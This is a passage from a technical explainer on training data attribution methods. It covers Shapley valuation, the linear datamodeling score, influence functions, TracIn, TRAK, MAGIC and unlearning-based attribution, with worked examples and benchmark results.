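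They tested DataScope by flipping labels in samples of 1,000 rows, usually with a 50% chance for each row, then correcting the labels in order, starting with the lowest-valued rows. They compared it with Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method, using 10 or 100 orders. DataScope was 100 to 1,000 times faster for logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for XGBoost, which uses decision trees. Correcting labels in DataScope's order gave models about as accurate as the sampling method did, and sometimes more accurate, particularly for text and images. DataScope could also value a million rows in minutes, whereas the sampling method could take an hour for 1,000.

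These tests show that the values help to find wrong labels. But DataScope calculates the values for the proxy, so the tests do not show that they match the real model's Shapley values. Karlaš and colleagues expect the proxy to fail when a model relies on a global property of the data, such as the balance between populations, and recommend sampling in those cases.

### The linear datamodeling score

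A method that gives every row a score should be able to predict what happens when we train on a different subset. *TRAK* (2023) turned this into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw *m* random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each and record its output on a test example.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of its rows to get a predicted output.
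4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the predicted outputs with that of the measured ones.

The LDS for a whole test set is the average of the LDS values for its examples. Suppose four rows have scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and we train on four subsets of two rows each.

| Rows in subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured margin | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
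| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. The LDS is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the LDS, so a high LDS does not mean that the predicted effects are the right size.

The number of subsets varies a lot between evaluations. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 models trained on random halves of the data, while *Daunce* (2025) uses 2,000 subsets.

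Training noise lowers the LDS even when the scores are good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for an ordinary correlation:

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. On CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so a method whose correlation would be 0.50 without training noise would score about 0.24 with one model per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with 20. Published scores are therefore hard to compare if the evaluations averaged different numbers of models. On two text data sets, λ was only 0.19 and 0.39, so the number of models matters less.

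Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models on each subset, measuring how much they differ, and subtracting that noise from the calculation. With this correction, they could estimate the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets:

corrected score = [(*m* + 1)ρ − 3τ] / (*m* − 2)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's τ. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96. In the four-subset example, ρ is 0.8 and τ is 0.67, so the corrected score is 1.0. The correction is right on average, but with so few subsets and one test example, the result could be far off.

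### What sums leave out

The LDS adds up the rows' scores, so, as *Daunce* notes, it assumes that their influence is additive. The duplicates A and B break this assumption. The three subsets of two rows, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, have margins of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Adding up the leave-one-out effects gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which ranks the subsets correctly, so their LDS is a perfect 1. But the same effects wrongly predict that deleting both A and B would leave the margin unchanged, when it would fall by 1. Adding up the Shapley values gives 1 for every subset, so they don't rank the subsets.

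An exact formula for the margin needs a term for the pair:

margin = *z*_A + *z*_B − *z*_A*z*_B + 0.5*z*_C

The product cancels the second copy's contribution when both copies are present. Rows can also be complementary. If a question requires two facts from different documents, the formula for a correct answer is *z*₁*z*₂, so neither document helps alone. A linear datamodel can only give each row its average contribution over the subsets used to fit the model.

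Adding a term for every pair and larger group soon becomes impossible. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, instead write the output as a sum of a few products, each with one simple factor per row or group of rows. The three-row margin needs only two products:

margin = (1 + 0.5*z*_C) − (1 − *z*_A)(1 − *z*_B)

With *d* groups and *R* products, such a datamodel has 2*dR* numbers to fit but can still represent interactions among all the groups at once.

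In one experiment, a small language model had to combine three steps of arithmetic, and 24 groups of training data supplied the steps, some of them redundantly. Heidari and colleagues trained a model from scratch on each of 1,024 subsets, out of 16.8 million possible ones. A chain-shaped version of their datamodel had 89% less error than a linear datamodel on new subsets, but they had designed the task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the gain was smaller, with their datamodel explaining 66.8% of the variation and the linear one explaining 57.9%.

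Additive scores can do much worse when used to choose a set of rows. Tailor and colleagues selected 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a new model on only those. Choosing the highest-scoring images under each of two gradient-based methods, which the next section explains, gave accuracies of 15.7% and 23.2%, compared with 30.8% for a random selection. Their own method, which picks one image at a time and gives less credit to images that resemble those already chosen, reached 35.3%. The additive methods did poorly in large part because they chose too many images of some classes and too few of others. Forcing equal numbers from each class improved them substantially, but they still did worse than the method that accounts for overlap.

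## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Fitting a datamodel or sampling Shapley values can take thousands of training runs, and most developers can afford to train a large model only once. Several methods therefore estimate the effect of removing data from a single run, using the gradients that training computes anyway.

### The influence function

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace influence functions to robust statistics in the 1970s, and their use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The formula needs five symbols:

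- *n* is the number of training rows.
- θ is the list of the model's parameters, at the values that minimize the average training loss.
- *g*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on row *z*, which shows how that loss changes as each parameter moves.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average loss. It shows how fast the gradient for each parameter changes as any parameter moves.
- *g*(*f*) is the gradient of *f*, the output we want to explain.

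The derivation takes four steps:

1. Give row *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes the average loss plus ε times the loss on *z*.
2. At any minimum the total gradient is zero. If the parameters move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about *H*Δθ, and row *z* adds about ε*g*(*z*). The two must cancel, so Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).
3. Removing the row takes away its share of the average, so ε is −1/*n* and Δθ is about (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).
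4. Multiply this movement by the output's gradient to get the change in the output.

effect of removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) *g*(*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

If *f* is the loss on a test example, a positive result means the row helped. Many papers drop the 1/*n*, which doesn't affect the ranking. Koh and Liang's version has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to a row.

In the three-row regression, the best weight is 2.5 and the curvature is 4. The prediction for an input of 2 is twice the weight, so its gradient is 2.

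| Row removed | Gradient of the row's loss | Estimated effect on the prediction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| (2, 6) | −4 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

The signs and the ranking are right, but the estimate for the last row is only a third of the true effect. The formula keeps the curvature fixed at 4, but removing a row also removes its contribution to the curvature, which for this row is two thirds of the total. One row among thousands usually contributes very little, so the error shrinks as the data grows. The error grows again when we remove a large group, as in PrIU's tests with a fifth of the data deleted.

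### How deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss there curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

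The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. This keeps the estimate finite but changes what it estimates. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001 and the constant is 0.1, the estimate in that direction shrinks about a hundredfold and no longer approximates the leave-one-out effect.

### Following the training path

If the regression is stopped early, after two steps, the weight is 1.6 and the prediction is 3.2. In the next table, the divisor stays at 3 after a row is removed, so the removal takes away only that row's contributions.

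| Row removed | Influence function at the final weight | TracIn | Derivative through both steps | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| (1, 2) | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| (2, 6) | −1.87 | −2.67 | −2.03 | −2.45 |

The influence function gets the sign wrong for the first row. At a weight of 1.6, that row pulls the weight down towards 1, so the formula implies that it lowered the prediction. But the row contributed only in the first step, when it pulled the weight up from 0.

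TracIn avoids this mistake by using earlier versions of the model. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines TracIn as a sum over several checkpoints, where each term is the training example's gradient multiplied by the test example's gradient and the learning rate. With a checkpoint at every step of the regression, the three rows' contributions add up to exactly 3.2. TracIn still overstates each row's effect because, like subtracting a row's recorded gradients, it ignores how each step affects later ones.

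Unrolling takes this response into account by treating all of training as one formula and differentiating it. In the regression, step 2 shrinks any change made in step 1 to 60% of its size, so TracIn's 0.13 for the first row becomes 0.08. In a network, the shrinkage depends on the curvature at every step and differs between directions. SOURCE approximates unrolling by dividing training into a few stages and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

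### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. Influence methods for large models differ mainly in what they use instead:

- Gradient similarity ignores the curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly.
- LiSSA never writes out the Hessian. It approximates the product *H*⁻¹*g* with a series of repeated multiplications, using samples of the training data.
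- K-FAC describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC adds a correction to the strength of each direction.
- TRAK compresses every gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and usually averages the results over several trained models.

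Correcting for curvature can greatly improve the estimate. *LoRIF* reports a test on GPT-2 in which gradient similarity had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.058. LoGRA, which uses compressed gradients of the same size but corrects for curvature, scored 0.312.

Even with the correction, these methods have trouble with repeated information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When each fact had only one document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct. EK-FAC's figure fell from 70% to 45%, while TracIn and SOURCE stayed below 35%.

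The loss is part of the problem. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of the log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], multiplied by *p* − 1. At a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is therefore only a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. When a document states a fact the model knows well, the gradient at the words that state it may be close to zero, and averaging over all the document's tokens makes their contribution even smaller.

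Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per invented fact and many irrelevant documents phrased like the question, these changes raised the share of right documents found by gradient similarity from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to 30–35%. The invented facts had distinctive words, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary text. On a separate benchmark of factual statements, the log-odds gradient improved the results of retraining for every method they tested, by a factor of up to 4.9.

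### Recording gradients during training

TRAK and EK-FAC normally run after training and make another pass through the data to recompute gradients that training already computed and discarded. *Traceprop* saves the gradients during training.

It can do so cheaply because of how gradients work in a linear layer, which multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights. For one token, the gradient for each weight is the input to that weight multiplied by the gradient at its output. With inputs of 2 and 1 and output gradients of 3 and −1, the four weights have gradients of 6, 3, −2 and −1. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but 2,000 numbers determine the whole gradient for a token. Traceprop uses those shorter lists as follows:

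1. During the forward pass, it saves each tracked layer's inputs. During the backward pass, it catches the gradients at the layer's outputs.
2. It shortens both lists with random projections, multiplies them together and adds up the results over the example's tokens. This gives a compressed gradient for each example.
3. It uses the same shortened lists to update two small tables that describe the layer's curvature, as in K-FAC.
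4. It stores the compressed gradient with the source file and row that the example came from.
5. When someone asks about a prediction, it corrects the stored gradients for curvature and multiplies them by the prediction's gradient.

The fourth step links the scores to the lineage record from data preparation. The bank could trace a missed fraud to influential training rows and then to rows in its raw files, without another pass through the training data.

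The next table shows how much longer training took with the recording turned on, compared with LogIX, a tool built on LoGRA.

| Model | Repeated runs of each | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 10 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11.3% | 27.0% |

The LogIX figures are for its fastest configuration. Its default configuration needs a separate pass to measure the curvature, which brought the total overhead at 1 billion parameters to 148%. Traceprop's own overhead grew fourfold from the smaller model to the larger one for unclear reasons, and the larger model also used a different number format, so the figures don't predict the overhead for even larger models. All the runs were fine-tunes with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, so they are also weak evidence about the overhead during pretraining.

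The speed did not reduce accuracy. On a transformer small enough to retrain hundreds of times, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX had 0.639. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.008. Without the curvature correction, Traceprop scored 0.586.

Both tools scored close to zero on Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Traceprop scored 0.070 and LogIX 0.065, compared with −0.014 for random scores. Because of training noise, even a perfect method would have scored only about 0.17 in this test, and that estimate was very uncertain. According to *Traceprop*, the scores were low because the pretrained model already had most of the features it needed and so barely depended on any single fine-tuning example.

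Tests with planted faults were also disappointing. To find mislabelled examples, the researcher scored each example's influence on itself, which separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.795, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. But this score is the example's gradient multiplied by itself, which is the square of the gradient's size, so ranking examples by gradient size gave exactly the same result. Correcting for curvature lowered the AUC to 0.781. For a planted backdoor, comparing internal representations of examples worked better than any gradient method. The choice of output may explain part of this failure, since it made a large difference in Li and colleagues' backdoor test.

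### Scoring whole source tables

If the bank joins a customer table to a purchase table, each training row has columns from both, so adding up row scores cannot separate the two tables' effects. *Traceprop* scores each table by multiplying two quantities. One is the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to that table's columns. The other is the total influence of the top-scoring rows from that source, divided by the source's usual share of the data so that large sources don't score higher just because of their size.

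The next table shows how often the top-ranked source was correct, averaged over sources and 20 seeds. The baseline uses the gradient for the columns alone.

| Data set | Rows | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,278 | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Home Credit (loan defaults) | 307,511 | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,303,607 | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank Marketing (phone campaigns) | 45,211 | 48.1% | 50.3% |

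The first three data sets combine several real sources. Bank Marketing is a single table that the researcher split into artificial sources, which may be why row influence added nothing there. The method needs a record of which source supplied each column, and it was still wrong in at least a third of cases on average.

### Compressing gradients further

Storing gradients for a large data set takes a lot of space, even after random projection. LoGRA's most accurate setting for GPT-2 needed 575 GiB for 233,000 training texts, and loading the gradients took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of queries. Shorter projections save space but make the scores less accurate.

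*LoRIF* saves storage by exploiting the large amount of repetition in a projected gradient, which is a table of numbers. The table of 6, 3, −2 and −1 is an extreme case. Its second row is the first divided by −3, so multiplying a single column by a single row reproduces the whole table. For a 96 by 96 table, storing one column and one row takes 192 numbers instead of 9,216. Real gradients sum contributions from many tokens and fit this pattern only roughly, so LoRIF can store several column-and-row pairs for greater accuracy. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature.

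| Method on GPT-2 | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA, long projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, 32 pairs per table | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, one pair per table | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

EK-FAC was the most accurate, but it recomputes every training gradient for each batch of queries. With one pair per table, LoRIF was nearly as accurate as medium LoGRA and used less than an eighth of the storage.

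Its creators also tested individual removals, which LDS does not measure. They picked 50 of 1,024 Wikipedia texts at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they fine-tuned GPT-2 once on all 1,024 texts and once without each chosen text, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. For each of 487 test passages, they averaged the effects over the seeds and compared them with the average scores.

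| Method | Average rank correlation with the measured effects | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

A correlation of 0.4 is useful for choosing which removals to try, but it leaves the ranking of most individual texts uncertain. Some noise probably remained in the measured effects even after 50 seeds, which would make the scores look less accurate than they are. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test passages but not the choice of the 50 texts.

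Removing texts in groups gave a clearer result. For each of ten test passages, the researchers removed a quarter of the full training set and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing the texts that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity by 13.1, while removing those it ranked lowest reduced it by 4.2. The increase partly reflects less training, because the model made the same number of passes over a smaller set. The decrease occurred despite the reduced training, so the scores had identified texts that made the passage harder to predict.

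### Differentiating through the whole of training

The derivative through both steps was the best estimate for the early-stopped regression. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the same kind of derivative exactly for neural networks. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how the output would change if that weight moved slightly. This derivative is called a metagradient. *MAGIC* predicts the effect of removing any set of examples by adding up their metagradients.

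The calculation works backwards from the final model. At each step, it finds how the examples in that batch affected the output through that update, then how the output depended on the model's state before the update. This requires the state at every step. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that the REPLAY algorithm stores only a few checkpoints and retrains from them to recover the states in between. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used metagradients on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

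MAGIC's predictions come close to the results of retraining. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The better of TRAK and EK-FAC scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the other two were off by roughly a factor of ten or more.

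These scores describe one particular training run. The retrained models used the same starting weights and data order as the original, so training noise could not lower MAGIC's scores. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over many seeds, which puts them at a disadvantage in this test. Averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds would also estimate that average, but would take proportionally more compute.

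MAGIC's main drawback is that every prediction needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. For 1,000 images, MAGIC would need as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC would barely change. With that many runs, an experimenter could instead train on random subsets and fit datamodels for all the images at once.

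MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting first. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as pretraining and start the calculation after them, but the data used in those steps then gets no score.

### Many predictions at a lower cost

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to explain many predictions. One backward calculation can handle a weighted sum of several predictions as easily as a single one. If many predictions depend on the training data in similar ways, calculations for a few well-chosen sums give most of the information that separate calculations would. Each calculation also needs a forward pass through training to work out how much each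 prediction has in common with the sum.

Their method, SPELL, chooses sums that give all predictions equal importance. The table shows its LDS for 500 predictions after 1% of the data is removed.

| Backward calculations | Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, random sums | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, random sums | 0.36 | 0.45 |
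| 100, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, one per prediction (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL beats random sums, but with a tenth of the calculations it reaches less than half of MAGIC's accuracy. Someone who needs only a few important predictions explained would do better to run MAGIC on each. A second method, MAGE, chooses sums that minimize the total error in the influence scores. On CIFAR-10 with 100 calculations, it cut this error to 16% of the scores' overall size, yet its LDS was only 0.34. Predictions with large scores dominate the total error, so MAGE can reproduce those scores well while doing badly on the rest.

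MAGIC can become less accurate when more data is removed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, but it stayed at 1.00 on the language model.

### Beyond adding up effects

This loss of accuracy comes from using a straight line to describe a curve. Suppose we reduce the weight of the row (2, 6) in the two-step regression by a fraction *z*, so that *z* = 1 removes it. The prediction is then

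3.2 − 2.03*z* − 0.43*z*²

MAGIC uses only the first two terms and predicts a fall of 2.03, while retraining gives 2.45. With several rows, such terms also describe how the rows interact.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a way to include the higher terms without storing one for every pair or larger group of rows. Each training run uses short polynomials in *z* instead of ordinary numbers and reduces the rows' weights in a new random combination. The coefficients of the resulting polynomials are random samples of the higher terms. After enough runs, one can use the stored results to predict how removing any small set of rows would change any output, including outputs that nobody had thought of during training.

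More computation can make this method's error as small as desired, which isn't true of methods that add up separate effects. Training, storage and time per prediction grow with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as much of each. Gunn's proof requires the higher terms to shrink quickly enough, a condition he calls stability. So far he has checked this condition only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, so it may not hold for large models.

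### Unlearning a group and comparing the models

For a large group, such as all the paintings in one style, we can build an approximate counterfactual model instead of adding up scores. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It starts from the fully trained model, uses machine unlearning to remove one group's influence, and measures how much less probable a generated image becomes. The group whose removal causes the largest drop gets the most credit. Because calculating the exact probability takes a lot of computation, GUDA uses a standard lower bound on it.

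The unlearning has two objectives. For images from the forgotten group, the model learns to remove noise as if the noisy image had come from similar images in the remaining data. For the remaining images, it learns to give the same outputs as the original model. In a text-to-image model, a prompt naming the forgotten style would not occur in the remaining data, so Murata and colleagues train the model to respond to it as the original model would if the prompt described another style.

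They checked the results against models retrained without each group. The table shows how often each method's top group matched the one from retraining, for 2,048 generated images and the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Agreement on the top class | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS (gradient-based) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Similarity of images | 66.2% | under a minute |
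| D-TRAK (TRAK adapted to diffusion models) | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining without each class | | 208 hours |

GUDA's lead over DAS amounts to about 23 images, so its main advantage is speed. TRAK did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. GUDA's ranking was much less reliable below the top few classes, and its average rank correlation with retraining across all ten classes was only 0.27. Its results also depend on the quality of the unlearning, as a different unlearning method lowered agreement on the top class to 61.9%.

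In a harder test with 16 artistic styles and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, GUDA agreed with retraining on the top style for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. GUDA took 9 hours, while retraining took 46. Each retrained model started from the same pretrained checkpoint and was fine-tuned without one style, so it still contained anything the checkpoint had already learned about that style.

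## Checking a trace and recognising a wrong one

Suppose an analyst at the bank receives a trace for a fraud that the filter missed. The trace lists raw rows, the steps that turned them into training rows, and an influence score for each training row. The checks that take the least compute need no training, so it makes sense to run them first and retrain only if the trace passes.

### Replaying the lineage

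The analyst runs the recorded steps on the raw rows named in the record and compares the result with the training row. A mismatch means the record lacks a row, a step or a setting. For example, the compliance report that *Traceprop* describes lists the source file, the row numbers and the names of the preprocessing steps, such as "normalize". The analyst can't repeat that step from its name alone, because it also requires figures from the rest of the column, such as its average.

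A record that reproduces the training row may still list unnecessary rows, since a record that listed the whole file would reproduce it too. To find them, the analyst can change one listed row at a time and replay the steps. If no change to a row alters the result, that row probably does not belong in the record. Replaying the lineage does not test the influence scores, which need separate checks.

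### Comparing with free baselines

Influence scores take a lot of computation, so they should reveal something a simpler ranking does not. Ranking examples by gradient size found mislabelled ones exactly as well as Traceprop's self-influence scores did.

Gradient size can also distort scores meant to explain a single prediction. Suppose the prediction's gradient has length 1, an outlier's gradient has length 10 and lies at 60 degrees to it, and a typical row's gradient has length 2 and points in the same direction as the prediction's. Taking dot products with the prediction's gradient gives the outlier a score of 5 and the typical row a score of 2. Dividing each score by the length of that row's gradient gives 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order.

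An easy way to detect this problem is to count how many different rows appear at the top across many predictions. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. The lists had room for 50,000 different images but contained only 4,869, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 51%. Dividing each score by a measure of the image's overall effect on the model raised the count to 26,430 and the probability to 93%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also describes a tendency for outliers to fill the top places.

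The outliers can really influence the model. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked examples, the model changed about ten times as much as when they removed the examples chosen by the adjusted score. The original lists are therefore useful for finding faulty data, but they do not explain why one particular payment passed.

For text, the usual baseline is BM25, a word search method that often outperformed attribution methods in earlier tests of tracing facts to their sources. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted labels consistently so that shared words no longer revealed the source, and the attribution methods then outperformed BM25.

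Language models may also need a baseline for answer format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* presents five sets of questions in seven formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured text. Gradients for different question sets in the same kind of format had a similarity of about 0.4 after correcting for noise. The similarity was about zero for the same questions in different kinds of format. If the top-ranked examples are all multiple-choice questions, the analyst should compare them with random multiple-choice questions.

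### Repeating the trace with another seed

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, swapping the order of just two examples between runs. One of the two examples had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

Consistency here means the overlap between two runs' lists, which is the number of rows in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 50 that share 25 rows have an overlap of 25/75, or 0.33. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 1,000 rows would have an overlap of about 0.03.

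Averaging scores over several seeds helps, but rows with the same average score can still differ in ways that matter. Panda and colleagues give the example of two harmful rows with the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. A bank that retrains once should remove the first row, but one that trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

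How much rankings vary depends on the method and the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports highly consistent rankings across seeds. *Small edits, large models* (2026) warns that MAGIC scores from one seed can contain noise that internal validation does not flag, and uses five seeds in its experiments.

Adding up scores by source can make them slightly more stable, because interchangeable examples can swap places without changing the source's total. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces models for tabular data to synthetic training tasks, this raised the stability of influence functions from 0.85 to 0.91 and of TracIn from 0.80 to 0.84. The two methods could still identify different tasks as important. Stability alone is weak evidence that a trace is correct, since ranking examples by length would also give the same list every time.

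### Planting data with a known effect

The analyst can also test the tracing method on a fault with a known source. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training rows are planted frauds from an invented shop, all labelled "ordinary". The analyst trains the filter, confirms that it misses a new fraud from that shop, and traces the mistake. If 15 of the 50 top-ranked rows in the trace are planted, the precision is 30%. A random list of 50 rows would contain two or three planted rows on average, for a precision of 5%.

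The method is clearly better than chance, but deleting the 50 rows it ranks highest would remove 35 rows that were not planted and leave 35 planted rows in place.

This test works only if the planted rows caused the mistake, so the analyst should train a second model without them and check that the mistake disappears. Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same logic to text already in the training data. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one language model on all the text and another without the sentences containing the pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. They did the same for facts.

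With the largest training set, the best influence method had a precision of up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, its precision was at most 35% in one collection of text and 26% in another. BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, which are easy to find by searching for a word.

Some of the apparent errors may have been relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top sentences named both the subject and the answer, while 66% named just one. Others were very short, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. Low precision can therefore mean either that the method failed or that unmarked sentences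 also mattered.

### Testing redundancy and distractors

Invented facts, like those of Yu and colleagues in the CATT benchmark, reduce this uncertainty. CATT, from October 2026, changes one property of the training data at a time. It uses the model Qwen3.5-4B and two tasks.

The first task uses the invented functions, each with one fixed answer. Another language model wrote the training documents, in styles ranging from tutorials to test files. The test questions use wording and numbers that do not appear in the documents. In the second task, each fact is a rule that sends a type of object, such as luggage, to one of two queues according to one of its four properties. The questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

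Yu and colleagues varied three things:

- **Redundancy:** each fact had between 1 and 50 differently worded documents.
- **Distractors:** in some versions of the function task, every real document had a matching one-line document that copied the wording of the test questions. It gave the same answer but for a different function.
- **Number of facts:** the data contained 25, 50 or 100 facts.

They trained three models for each version of the data, changing only the data order between them. The training recipe was nearly the same for every version, at about 1,000 steps, except that adding distractors doubled the number of steps. The number of passes over each document fell from 200 with one document per fact to 4 with 50 documents per fact, so some of the apparent effect of redundancy may come from seeing each document less often.

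For a fact with *N* documents, the benchmark measures recall as the share of those documents ranked in the top *N*. A random ranking would score about 2% with 50 facts, or 1% with distractors.

Distractors reduced TRAK's recall on the function task even more than redundancy did, to almost zero even with one document per fact. The number of facts generally mattered less, though with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 67% with 50 facts to 22% with 100.

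The next table shows how much recall improved when Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Each cell gives recall with the usual score, then with the token-level score, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. TrackStar corrects gradients for curvature and then scales them to the same length.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
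|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 7% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 4% → 31% |
| EK-FAC | 59% → 100% | 6% → 100% | 19% → 55% |
| TracIn, computed by layer | 14% → 100% | 4% → 99% | 6% → 32% |
| TRAK, computed by layer | 62% → 87% | 0% → 67% | 7% → 6% |
| TrackStar | 14% → 96% | 3% → 13% | 7% → 32% |
| BM25 (no token-level version) | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Distractors did much of their damage because they were shorter than the real documents, with about 12 tokens each compared with about 250. Averaging over all tokens therefore diluted the real documents' scores far more. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised gradient similarity's recall from 5% to 85%.

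TRAK had a further problem because it gives more weight to documents that the model predicts poorly. The model had learned the real documents much better than the distractors, so with this weighting TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question. The token-level version in the table leaves the weight out.

BM25 did so well because the questions and the right documents share distinctive words. A high score on this benchmark does not show that a method is better than a word search. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. In the versions that Yu and colleagues checked, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%, so the results may not carry over to models with gentler training.

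### Removing the top-ranked values

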